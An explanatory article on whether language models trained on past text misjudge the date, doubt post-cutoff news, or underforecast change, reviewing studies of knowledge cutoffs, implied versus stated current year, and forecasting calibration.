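# Do AI models trained on past text underestimate change?

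## Why text from the past might distort judgments about change

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write by predicting, piece by piece, what text comes next. A model learns about the world from text written before a certain date, but people use it for months or years afterward. This gap might make a model's judgments about change inaccurate. The model might get the date wrong, treat true news as false (as Google's Gemini 3 did when told the year was 2025), or underestimate how often or how soon new developments will occur.

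### From training to use

Developers build a model in stages. The first and largest is pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text to predict each token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Developers have to stop collecting text at some point, and the date after which the training data contain little or nothing is called the model's knowledge cutoff. Pre-training produces a base model, which can only continue a text. Post-training uses far less data to turn the base model into an assistant that follows instructions. Developers then test the model and release it.

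From then on, the model's stored knowledge stays the same unless the developer trains it again. Only the text it is given changes. Developers usually put a system prompt before each conversation, often including the current date, and some products let the model search the web.

Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.1* shows how long the gap between a model's training data and its use can be. The model's training data end in June 2026. Anthropic released it on September 1, 2026 and promises not to retire it before September 1, 2027, when its knowledge will be about fourteen months old. The same page still offered Claude Haiku 4.5, which has a cutoff of February 2025. In *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, Google DeepMind dates one recent model's knowledge to March 2026 but warns that it may stop at January 2025 in some domains.

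### Three claims

"Old text distorts judgments of change" bundles together three claims that need different tests.

A model trained on past text could underestimate change in three ways. It may be wrong about how much time has passed since its cutoff, which a tester can check by asking for the date without supplying one. It may treat true reports of new things as doubtful, which a tester can check by showing it genuine news from after the cutoff. It may also give unprecedented developments too little probability or date them too late. Testing this requires collecting forecasts and waiting for the outcomes, or using questions whose outcomes came in after the cutoff.

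A model can fail any one of these tests and pass the others. Putting the correct date in the system prompt fixes errors about the date but may not improve the model's forecasts. A model that gives the year as 2026 when it is 2027 could still predict the events of 2027 very well. A model could also treat every news story a user pastes in as true and still predict that nothing further will happen.

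### Reasons to expect a pull towards the past

The date is the simplest example. No text in the training data describes the period in which people will use the model, so any sense of "now" the model learns from that text will fall near the end of the data. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, traced one way this happens. After the words "In 1960 there", a model predicts "was"; for a year far enough ahead, it predicts "will" or "is". The year at which the tense changes reflects the pre-training text. The year a model gives when asked forms later, in post-training, but neither process lets the model track the current date.

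Models could doubt true reports because of the way they handle improbable text. The surprise of a text, measured in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability a model assigns to it. A text with a probability of one half carries one bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand carries about ten. In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) added up the surprise of all the tokens in a text, divided the total by the text's length in characters, and plotted the result against the text's date. Surprise tended to rise over time for BBC news but stayed flat for Wikipedia, apparently because new Wikipedia articles mostly cover old matters. When GPT-4o sorted a sample, it labelled 98% of the Wikipedia pieces as historical and 92% of the BBC pieces as recent. The rise in surprise therefore seems to come more from new events than from new documents.

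A true report of something new therefore resembles a fabricated one, because both contain names, version numbers and office-holders that conflict with what the model has stored. The problem may be worst for the most important reports. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) uses perplexity to identify surprising science and links it to later impact. But finding a text improbable is very different from judging it false. A reader can be astonished by a resignation and still believe it at once. Surprise also depends on wording. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, scientific preprints became much less surprising around March 2024, which the researchers attributed to scientists starting to write like chatbots.

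For forecasts, the argument is that predicting past text rewards whatever was usual in the past. *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, puts this most bluntly, saying that AI trained on past data is "necessarily always backward looking" because its outputs are a function of its inputs. Its main example is Airbnb. In the mid-2000s no data suggested that travellers would pay to sleep in strangers' homes, and investors and lodging experts dismissed the idea. The founders went ahead anyway and built a way for strangers to trust each other, which created the missing data. The column also cites evidence that venture capitalists who rely on data-driven tools tend to favour startups that resemble earlier ones, and that such startups are less likely to become major successes.

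Some of the column's support is dated, because it relies on puzzles that the models of 2024 failed, including a set called ARC. Its central argument also does not show that old evidence leads to forecasts of no change. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse has only past observations, and so did Airbnb's founders, though the founders could run an experiment and learn from it. A model whose knowledge stopped in June 2026 cannot learn that way unless someone gives it the results. This is a fair criticism of models, but it concerns their lack of new evidence.

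### Reasons to doubt it

Past text describes many changes, including wars, pandemics, inventions and rising trends. A model that has learned a rising trend can extend it. It could also learn base rates for novelty, such as how often records have been broken or governments have collapsed.

Pre-training discourages models from being too sure that things will stay the same. The less probability a model gives to the token that actually comes next, the larger the penalty, so a model that almost rules out something new is penalized heavily when it appears. But developers typically mix documents from all years together, many of them undated, so the model rarely has to predict 2016 using only text from 2015 and earlier. It may learn how often new things appear in text rather than how often they appear in the world.

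Text from the past could also easily lead models to overestimate change. Newspapers cover coups and skip the countries where nothing happened. Press releases promise radical change, and science fiction depicts it. Zhu and colleagues allow for both errors, calling over-reliance on the past "nostalgia bias" and over-emphasis on the new "neophilia bias." They expected neophilia bias to be less common because models train on historical data, but this assumes that such training makes models underestimate change, which is the question at issue.

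The measurements so far conflict. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) found that models tended to guess that most events would not happen, which is often right but takes no skill. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found the opposite. Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and subtracted the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from each stated probability. An unbiased forecaster would average zero. The three models averaged +0.118, +0.071 and +0.140, so they gave "yes" too high a probability overall. On technology questions the figure was +0.249, though from only 24 questions. Human forecasters on the site had erred by almost the same amount on technology before ChatGPT existed, and Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training text. The models are now old, some answers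 had probably leaked into their training data, and "yes" does not always mean change, but a simple tendency to predict that nothing will happen should not produce these positive averages.

Human forecasts are themselves part of the training text, and they miss in both directions. *Language models surprised us* recounts how superforecasters, people with excellent records at prediction, expected the best AI model of June 2022 to score about 13% on MATH, a test of mathematical problems. It scored 50%. For 2025, forecasters of AI progress overshot instead, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

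Developers can also train models directly for forecasting. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) argues that models trained this way might have advantages over people, since they can draw on vast amounts of text across thousands of topics and revise their forecasts quickly as news comes in. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes people who use AI forecasters to beat prediction markets. So even if old text is a handicap, it does not keep such systems from forecasting well.

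A forecast may be too low for reasons unrelated to the age of the training text. The forecasting company FutureSearch asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 whether the United States would carry out a drone strike or airstrike inside Venezuela between October 15 and the end of 2025. The agent gave a probability of 15%, but a CIA drone hit an empty dock there on December 24. *Agents sometimes catastrophize* explains that the agent listed good reasons why a major attack was unlikely, such as air defences and too few troops for an invasion, and then applied the low probability to any strike. A model with up-to-date knowledge could misread the question in the same way.

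### Fifty quiet years

A forecaster who has only the past to go on can estimate the chance of change with Laplace's rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century. The rule is the classical way to estimate, for example, how likely something is to happen next year if it has not happened in the last 50 years. Zabell (1991) presents it as the classical form of a common answer to David Hume's question of why anyone should expect the future to resemble the past.

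The rule starts by assuming that every yearly chance between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. It then updates on the record using Bayes' theorem and takes the average. For an event that occurred in S of T years, the chance for the next year is (S + 1)/(T + 2), as if the record contained one extra year with the event and one extra year without it. With S = 0 and T = 50, that is 1/52, or about 2%.

If 100 such things each have a 1-in-52 chance of happening next year, about two of them can be expected to happen. If they are independent, the chance that none happens is (51/52)^100, or about 14%. So although a prediction that any particular one won't happen has about a 98% chance of being right, a prediction that none will happen has about an 86% chance of being wrong.

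Common measures of accuracy barely penalize this mistake. The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. Lower is better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. (The agent's 15% for Venezuela scored 0.72.) If two of the hundred things happen, a forecaster who gave all hundred a 2% chance scores 0.0196, and one who gave them all zero scores 0.0200. A 2022 fable on Astral Codex Ten makes the same point with a futurist who dismisses every predicted upheaval, has the best Brier score, and could be replaced by a rock with the words "NOTHING EVER CHANGES OR IS INTERESTING" chiselled into it. Consulting several experts doesn't help much if they all secretly rely on the same assumption that nothing changes. Spiro's three models came close to that, with an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to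 0.3 between human forecasters.

Checking calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, does reveal the rock's error. The check compares the sum of the probabilities a forecaster gave to all hundred things with the number that happened. The rock's sum is zero, which is too low if any of them happened.

The 2% is open to dispute, partly because Laplace's rule gives different answers for different time units. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, give the example of a region with no earthquakes in ten years. The rule puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3 if the decade counts as one trial, but at 11/21 if it counts as ten yearly trials. For an event with no occurrences in T years, they propose 1/(1 + t/T) as the chance of t more years without one. After 50 quiet years, this still gives about a 2% chance that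 the event happens in the next year. Over the fourteen months from the end of Claude Fable 5.1's training data to its earliest retirement, one would expect 2.3 of the hundred things to happen.

*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* raises a more serious objection, that the rule usually overestimates the chance of unprecedented events. At the start of a record it gives them a 50% chance, which would have meant even odds of nuclear war in 1950. The paper proposes using 1/(N + M + 2) after N years without the event, with M chosen from comparable cases. If M is 50, we would expect about one of the hundred things to happen each year instead of two. Laplace's rule can also underestimate the chance of an event, because it assumes that the chance is the same every year, while engineers working on an unsolved problem may get closer to an answer each year.

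The choice of which cases to include in a test can also distort its results, which is called a selection effect. A list of a hundred absurd things that have never happened would give the rock a perfect record. A list compiled afterwards from things that did happen has the opposite effect and will make even a well-calibrated forecaster look too cautious.

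## Finding out where a model's knowledge ends

Testers need to know when a model's knowledge ends before they can test whether it disbelieves news from after its cutoff or forecasts too little change beyond it. Developers usually publish a cutoff date, but it often differs from the date the model gives when asked, and tests of what the model knows often produce a third. If testers assume a cutoff that is too late, events the model never learned about will look like facts it failed to recall. If they assume one that is too early, a forecasting test may include questions whose answers the model has already learned.

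Outside researchers have mostly estimated when a model's knowledge ends by measuring how well it predicts text from different dates or by asking it about events with known dates. The verb-tense test by van Adrichem and colleagues provides another estimate.

### Surprise at old versions of a page

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of an effective cutoff, which can differ from the developer's stated date and vary by subject. The models the researchers tested are now old, but developers released the training data for many of them, so the researchers could look for the causes of these differences.

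The researchers took 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles and downloaded the version of each that was online in each month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits of surprise per token, so a perplexity of 8 is equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. For each month, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, because the model predicts that month's versions best. The low point is often broad, so the cutoff is better treated as a range of dates.

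News articles don't have monthly versions, so the researchers used 500 different New York Times articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020. They then looked for the point where surprise began to rise. For models whose web text ended in 2020, it rose early that year, as expected.

The Wikipedia results were less consistent. Three models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, had the lowest surprise for Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy. Another model, RedPajamas, had training data that included a copy from March 2023, but its surprise was lowest for versions from mid-2019, nearly four years earlier.

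One cause is that new crawls of the web contain a lot of old text. Many developers rely on Common Crawl, a public archive that repeatedly copies large parts of the web. A 2023 crawl includes pages that nobody has updated for years, including other sites' copies of Wikipedia articles. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajamas' training data were versions from before 2023. The developers of another model, FalconRW, excluded wikipedia.org from their data, but the model still best predicted Wikipedia versions from around January 2020. This happened because other websites had copied the articles.

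The other cause is that developers' software for removing duplicates misses many of them. FalconRW's data contained two copies of the Wikipedia article on the Qing dynasty that differed only in their footnote numbers, and RedPajamas' data contained ten copies of the article on the actor Adam Sandler. Developers usually include the newest official copy of Wikipedia only once, so the older copies outnumber it. The Pile's creators avoided this problem by including their Wikipedia copy three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested a version of the model Pythia trained without those repeats, the sharp low point in March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier.

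This is one way training could bias a model towards older information. A model may have processed the 2019 version of a page many times and the 2023 version only once. It could then have some knowledge of the newer facts but still assign a higher probability to the older wording. But Cheng and colleagues measured only familiarity and did not test whether the models gave outdated answers.

### Questions about dated events

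The surprise method requires the probabilities that a model assigns to each token, which many companies keep private. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) built *LLMLagBench*, which needs only a model's answers. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them. They checked the questions by hand and kept 1,713, about seven for each week, whose answers were hard to predict before the event. A question about who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024 met this standard, but one about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 did not.

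They told each model to answer briefly and to write "I don't know" if it didn't know. A second model then scored each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matched the reference answer. On a sample of 500 questions, these scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators. The researchers then put the scores in order of date and used an algorithm called PELT to split them into stretches with different averages. Extra splits always fit the data better, so PELT adds one only if it improves the fit by more than a set penalty. The last drop in the average score is the best estimate of where the model's knowledge ends.

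xAI's Grok-4 averaged about 1.7 until late 2024, when its scores collapsed and the share of questions it declined to answer rose from 6.5% to 77%. That matches xAI's stated cutoff of November 2024. But when the researchers asked Grok-4 for its cutoff, it gave November 2023 (October, in their summary of results). The table compares eight of the 35 models they tested.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own date | Measured drops |
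|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Nov 2024 | Nov 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Apr 2024 | Sep 2022 | Sep 2023, Mar 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Feb 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023, Sep 2023 |
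| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | Apr 2025 | Feb 2023, Jan 2025 |

Many models have two drops. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have first trained it on text up to early 2023 and added a smaller amount of newer text later. That seems doubtful, because 18 of the 35 models, from ten developers, show a drop in January or February 2023, and so many developers are unlikely to have stopped collecting text at the same time. The questions may get harder at that point, or there may be less of the web text that all these developers use.

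Scores can also drop because a model declines to answer questions it could have got right. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added a system prompt saying its cutoff was November 2023, a month later than the official date, it correctly answered November 15. It might have guessed, since newspapers in October were already discussing a November meeting.

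Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, used multiple-choice questions to avoid refusals. They tested models on 2,226 American financial facts from 1999 to 2026, such as the inflation rate in June 2023. For numerical facts, they offered four values about one typical monthly change apart, and they did not count questions that a model could answer by repeating the previous month's figure. Guessing would give about 27% accuracy. GPT-5 got 76% right, but when the options also let it mark each answer as known or a guess, it marked only 38% of the full set as known. Among the answers it marked as guesses, 75% were right for facts from before its measured cutoff, compared with 33% for facts from after it. For example, it picked the correct closing price of Intel shares for January 2021 but marked it as a guess. A model's "I don't know" is therefore weak evidence that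 an event came after its cutoff.

The measured date also depends heavily on the subject. Llama 3.3 70B's answers about news stayed accurate until September 2023, but in tests by Qian and colleagues, its accuracy on financial figures fell to chance after mid-2021. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave models only a date and asked 20 times which way a market outcome had gone. On that test, the closely related Llama 3.1 70B recalled outcomes up to December 2023, the cutoff stated by its developer, Meta. Across all the models Jia tested, the measured cutoffs were up to eight months earlier than the developers' dates. A single date for a whole model hides these differences. Google DeepMind, for example, warns that Gemini 3.8 Flash's knowledge may end fourteen months earlier in some domains.

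### Do models place their own cutoff too early?

Models usually give a date for their own cutoff that is too early. Pęzik and colleagues tested 35 models, and for 33 of them the model's own date can be compared with the last measured drop. The model's date was earlier in 21 cases, the same in three and later in nine. The median model's date was seven months too early. Developers had published a cutoff date for 23 of the models, and the model's own date was earlier than the developer's in 17 cases and the same in the other six.

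Four of the nine models that placed their cutoff too late were Meta's Llama models. Three gave December 2023 and one gave August 2024. These dates matched Meta's, even though the models' scores had dropped three to nine months earlier. The models were probably repeating a date that Meta had supplied in training or in a prompt, so their answers are weak evidence of whether a model can work out its own cutoff from what it knows.

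Some of the early dates may also have come from other models' answers. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models gave September 2021 as their cutoff, although their scores held up until the summer of 2023. September 2021 was the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind early ChatGPT. Many people posted ChatGPT's answers online, so newer models may have picked up the date from those posts. Pęzik and colleagues suggest instead that OpenAI may have trained the models to answer very cautiously when asked about their knowledge, but their test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

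### Why the last months are thin

A third explanation, which applies to almost any model, is that people go on writing about a month for years after it ends. The first news reports appear within days, but trials, official inquiries, revised statistics, encyclopedia articles and passing mentions come later. Suppose, for illustration, that people wrote equal amounts about March 2024 in each of the following 24 months. A developer who stopped collecting text at the end of June 2024 would have only an eighth of it. News coverage is more concentrated at the start, but the training data will still contain less text about the last months before the cutoff than people eventually write.

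If so, a model's scores should decline before its cutoff. They roughly do on the online leaderboard of Pęzik and colleagues, which includes newer models and gives scores by month. GPT-5, which has a cutoff of September 2024 according to OpenAI, scored 1.86 for events in May 2024, 1.46 for June, 0.91 for July, 0.89 for August and 0.51 for September. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell much earlier relative to its cutoff, which the leaderboard lists as August 2025. It dropped from 1.50 for December 2024 to 1.09 for January, 0.62 for February and 0.21 for March. Each month has only about 30 questions, so small changes mean little (Opus 4.5 went back up to 0.46 in April), but the overall decline is too large to be noise.

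GPT-4o's score, by contrast, fell abruptly, from 0.97 for October 2023 to 0.07 for November. This may be because OpenAI trained it to decline questions about anything after its official cutoff, as the Biden and Xi example also suggests.

One possible reason models date the end of their training data too early is that the data contains little text about its final months, and even less that treats those months as the present. A model that estimates the end date from how much it has learned about each period will tend to guess too early.

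### From cutoff to release

Developers face the same problem when they choose which date to publish. In its documentation, Anthropic distinguishes between a reliable knowledge cutoff, the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable, and a training data cutoff, the date when the training data end. Claude Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge cutoff is February 2025, but according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, its training data run to July 2025.

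Anthropic gives the same month for both cutoffs in its newer models. Its *Claude Fable 5* puts them in January 2026, and for Claude Fable 5.1 Anthropic puts them in June 2026. Anthropic may have found a way to cover recent months better, for example by giving new text more weight in training. LLMLagBench can't be used to check this, because its questions stop in October 2025.

The next table gives the number of full months between stated cutoff and release for ten models. Where a developer names only a month, the count starts at the end of that month. The OpenAI dates come from *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), and the release dates of Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro come from the LLMLagBench leaderboard.

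| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Lag in full months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Oct 1, 2023 | May 2024 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Jun 1, 2024 | Apr 2025 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | May 2025 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | Sep 30, 2024 | Aug 2025 | 10 |
| GPT-5.1 | Sep 30, 2024 | Nov 2025 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Jan 2025 | Nov 2025 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Aug 2025 | Nov 2025 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | Aug 31, 2025 | Dec 2025 | 3 |
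| Claude Fable 5 | Jan 2026 | Jun 2026 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Jun 2026 | Sep 2026 | 2 |

The median lag is between five and six months, but it has been shrinking, as Paleka and colleagues noticed in 2025. The last four models in the table came out two to four months after their stated cutoffs.

Stated cutoffs understate how out of date a model's knowledge is. Claude Opus 4.5 came out less than three months after its training data ended, but about ten months after the point where its scores on news questions began to fall. The four newest models Anthropic lists, including Claude Fable 5.2, have a cutoff of June 2026, so by early December 2026 they lacked five months of news.

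Users may not notice when a model's knowledge cutoff affects its answer. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. The model relied on older, less protective American standards and did not warn that its information might be out of date. The European Union had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024, two months after the model's stated cutoff and five months before its release.

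## Which year a model takes it to be

Even with the exact date its training data ended, a model can only guess how long ago that was unless the conversation supplies the current date. Van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford measured which year language models treat as the present, both by looking at the tense of the models' verbs and by asking them directly. The year implied by a model's verbs can differ by more than a decade from the year it gives when asked, and changing one usually doesn't change the other.

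### The year implied by verb tense

The tense test gives a model the words "In [year] there" for each year from 1950 to 2050 and compares the probabilities of five possible next words. "Was" and "were" count as past. "Is", "are" and "will" count together as present or future, because "In 2025 there is" can introduce an event that hasn't happened yet, such as an election. The implied year is the first one for which the present and future words together are more probable than the past ones.

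In 13 base models with 1 to 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), the implied year differed from the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years, or about ten months. When the prompt also named a month, the average error fell to 0.75 years, and more than half of that came from one model, OLMo2-7B, whose implied date was January 2029. The surprise method of Cheng and colleagues was off by 2.71 years, though they designed it to find the version of Wikipedia a model predicts best rather than its training cutoff.

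The tense test implied too early a year for eight of the 13 models, the right year for four and too late a year for one. Early errors are probably more common because people write about a year in the present or future tense until it ends and in the past tense afterwards. By December 2023, people had been writing about 2022 in the past tense for a full year, but had written almost nothing about 2023 that way. The switch between tenses should therefore fall in the last year of the data or slightly before it.

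Simple counting supports this explanation. The researchers counted how often each tense directly followed "In [year] there" in samples of the training text of OLMo2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. OLMo2 models are pre-trained in two stages, first on a large amount of general web text and then on a smaller amount of selected text. The counts alone implied 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second, compared with 2022 and 2024 for OLMo2-7B. Since word counts can imply a year without any estimate of today's date, a model's implied year may only reflect how its training text uses verbs.

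The pattern holds when the verb comes before the year, as in "The mood was celebratory in 2019", but disappears when the prompt names an event instead of a year. The OLMo2 models preferred the past tense after "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there", even though the prompt refers to 2028.

The researchers also tried to infer what year the models took it to be by asking for the latest holder of 18 titles and offices. A model that names PyeongChang as the most recent host of the Winter Olympics is answering as if it were between 2018 and 2021. The base versions of OLMo2 gave an answer that was current in 2023 for 4% of prompts and a real but outdated answer for 81%. *Set the Clock* (2024) found something similar in Meta's Llama 2, which had training data up to 2022 but mostly answered questions with facts from earlier years, such as 2019. Training the model to use its latest knowledge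 improved its performance on 2022 answers by up to 62%, so it must have already known many of the newer facts. A model that judged the date by the first facts it recalled would place the present several years too early.

### The year a model states

For the direct test, the researchers used ten prompts and averaged the years the model gave. Base models got unfinished sentences such as "Today, the year is", and assistants got questions or instructions. The table shows results for the two OLMo2 models through their training. These models have 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and a cutoff of December 2023.

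| Stage of training | Most frequent year in the data | Stated year (1B, 7B) | Implied year (1B, 7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, stage 1 | 2008 | 2015, 2016 | 2021, 2022 |
| Pre-training, stage 2 | 2010 | 2011, 2016 | 2023, 2024 |
| Post-training | 2023 | 2023, 2023 | little change |

The most frequent year is the one that appears most often after the word "In". In the pre-training data, that year is long before the cutoff, probably because people had well over a decade to write about 2008 and 2010. The amount of text about a year matters less in the tense test, which compares past and future verbs for the same year.

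Before post-training, the models did not answer the direct question consistently. The smaller model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the ten prompts, and it gave the years it named a probability of only about 6%. Supervised fine-tuning is the first step of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. After this step, both models answered 2023 to every prompt, with average probabilities of 60% and 53%.

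The change could have come from learning to answer questions or from seeing recent years in the examples. To separate these causes, the researchers fine-tuned the smaller model again after removing every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data. The model then answered 2021 every time, assigning that year a probability of 19%. Learning to answer questions was therefore enough to make the answers agree, but the years in the examples made them later and more confident.

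The researchers then made eight versions of the data, shifting every four-digit number in each version by a fixed amount, from 35 years back to 200 years forward. The year the model gave matched the target in seven cases and was one year late in the eighth. A model trained on examples shifted forward by 200 years gave the year as 2223. So the dates in post-training examples can set the year a model gives, whether or not the developer intends it. This makes it more plausible that OpenAI's gpt-oss models got their claimed cutoff of September 2021 from copies of old ChatGPT answers.

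### Evidence for separate mechanisms

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers that the next layer builds on. The researchers looked for a single direction in these numbers that controls tense in OLMo2-7B. They ran the model on a prompt such as "In 1960, there", copied the value along that direction at the last token of the year, and pasted it into a run on a prompt such as "In 2040, there". If the direction separates past years from future ones, the model should now predict "was" for 2040.

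They found such a direction in layers 4 to 22. A direction chosen at random gave the expected tense in only 14% of trials, which is the share of pairs in which both prompts called for the same tense. The model seems to use the direction to sort years into past and not past, much as a model looks up an attribute of a person or city. This result does not show that the model stores a separate value for "now".

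They also disabled small parts of the network, each spanning five layers at a single token, and recorded how much the output changed. For the tense prompts, the tokens of the year mattered most in the early layers. When the prompt asked for the date directly, the important tokens and layers differed between "What is the current year?", "Current year:" and two prompts asking for today's date. The most influential token was often the first one in the prompt, even when it had nothing to do with time.

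These tests used only one model, and failing to find a shared mechanism is weaker evidence than finding one. The attempts to change the year make the separation more convincing, though.

### Attempts to change the year

The easiest way to change which year a model takes it to be is to put "The current year is [target]" in the system prompt. The researchers tried this on OLMo2-1B with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250 as the target. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model stated the target year in 50.7% of cases. After fine-tuning that gave it practice using a year in the system prompt, it did so in 94.6% of cases. The implied year matched the target in only 1.4% of cases after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7% after fine-tuning with the year in the prompt.

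They also tested the models fine-tuned on shifted dates, along with two methods for editing the network's parameters directly, one aimed at the stated year and the other at the implied year. The table gives the results for two of the eight targets they used for comparison.

| Method | Target 2005: stated, implied | Target 2041: stated, implied |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt after ordinary fine-tuning | 2007, 2020 | 2039, 2024 |
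| Prompt after practice with prompts | 2005, 2020 | 2041, 2024 |
| Fine-tuning on shifted dates | 2005, 2020 | 2041, 2040 |
| Edit aimed at the stated year | 2005, 2023 | 2041, 2020 |
| Edit aimed at the implied year | 2023, 1999 | 2023, 2041 |

Each edit changed the year it was meant to change and barely affected the other. For all eight targets, the edit for the implied year brought it within six years of the target, while the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023.

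Fine-tuning on shifted dates came closer to moving both years than the overall result suggests. Van Adrichem and colleagues count it as a failure because the implied year matched the target exactly in only one of eight cases, but the misses depended on the direction of the shift. For the four targets before 2023, the implied year stayed at 2020. For 2029, 2041 and 2058, it reached 2029, 2040 and 2050, and the only forward shift that had no effect was the one of 200 years. Developers who want to correct for the time since the cutoff need to move a model in the direction that worked, forward, by a year or two.

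The 1.7% for prompting has a similar weakness. The implied year stayed in the range from 2019 to 2030, so it could have matched at most 12 of the 351 targets, or 3.4%. Most of those targets, such as 1900 and 2250, are irrelevant to a model in ordinary use. The result shows that a prompt can't move the implied year very far, but it provides much less evidence about whether a prompt can move it from 2023 to 2025.

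The researchers repeated the prompting test on nine newer models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families, with up to 27 billion parameters, and got mixed results. The largest Qwen model stated the right year for every target, and its implied year was right for 53.3% of them. A Qwen model a third of the size also stated every year correctly, but its implied year was right for only 1.1% of targets. The largest Gemma model's stated year was right for 29.6% of targets and its implied year for 25.6%. Accuracy showed no clear trend with size, so these results are a poor guide to the much larger models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which the researchers did not test.

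A larger gap in the evidence is that nobody has shown the implied year affects anything except verb tense. The experiments did not test whether a model with an implied year of 2023 doubts news from 2025 or makes worse forecasts about 2026. Such a model might write "In 2025 there will be" and still accept the news and forecast well.

Other experiments show that a date in the prompt can change a model's statements about its knowledge without stopping it from using that knowledge. Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict financial figures for past months. When they told it to answer as if it were the end of the previous month, the share of answers in which it claimed prior knowledge of the outcome fell from 39% to 1%. Its accuracy barely changed, so it was still using that knowledge.

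A date can also affect answers that have nothing to do with time. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) tested six open models on general knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and programming, changing only the date in the system prompt. Between two dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong, but the switches largely cancelled out and scores moved by only about two percentage points. Moving the date by one day flipped 4.3% of answers, about as many as processing the questions in smaller batches. Dates in 1970 and 2000, long before any of the models' cutoffs, were no more disruptive than recent ones. The models seem to treat the date here like any other small change in the prompt, not as information about how much time has passed.

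### What a model should guess

A model without a date can still make a sensible guess, because users only ever reach it after its release. Suppose people use it evenly from its release until its retirement. The best guess is then the middle of that period:

best guess = cutoff + lag to release + half the period of use

The midpoint is as likely to be too early as too late and gives the smallest average error, whereas the cutoff itself is always too early a guess.

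Anthropic publishes all the dates needed for this calculation. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, fourteen months after releasing it, according to its *Model deprecations*. The table applies the formula to that model and two newer ones, assuming Anthropic retires the newer two on the earliest date it allows.

| Model | Cutoff | Period of use | Best guess | Use in cutoff year | Use in next year |
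|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Jul 2025 | Sep 29, 2025 to Nov 30, 2026 | Late Apr 2026 | 22% | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jan 2026 | Jun 9, 2026 to Jun 9, 2027 | Early Dec 2026 | 56% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Jun 2026 | Sep 1, 2026 to Sep 1, 2027 | Early Mar 2027 | 33% | 67% |

If Sonnet 4.5 had always answered "2025", the year of its cutoff, it would have been right for 22% of the time it was in use, and the correct answer for the other 78% was "2026". Claude Fable 5 is an exception because its data end in January, so it could be in use for more than half a year before the year changes.

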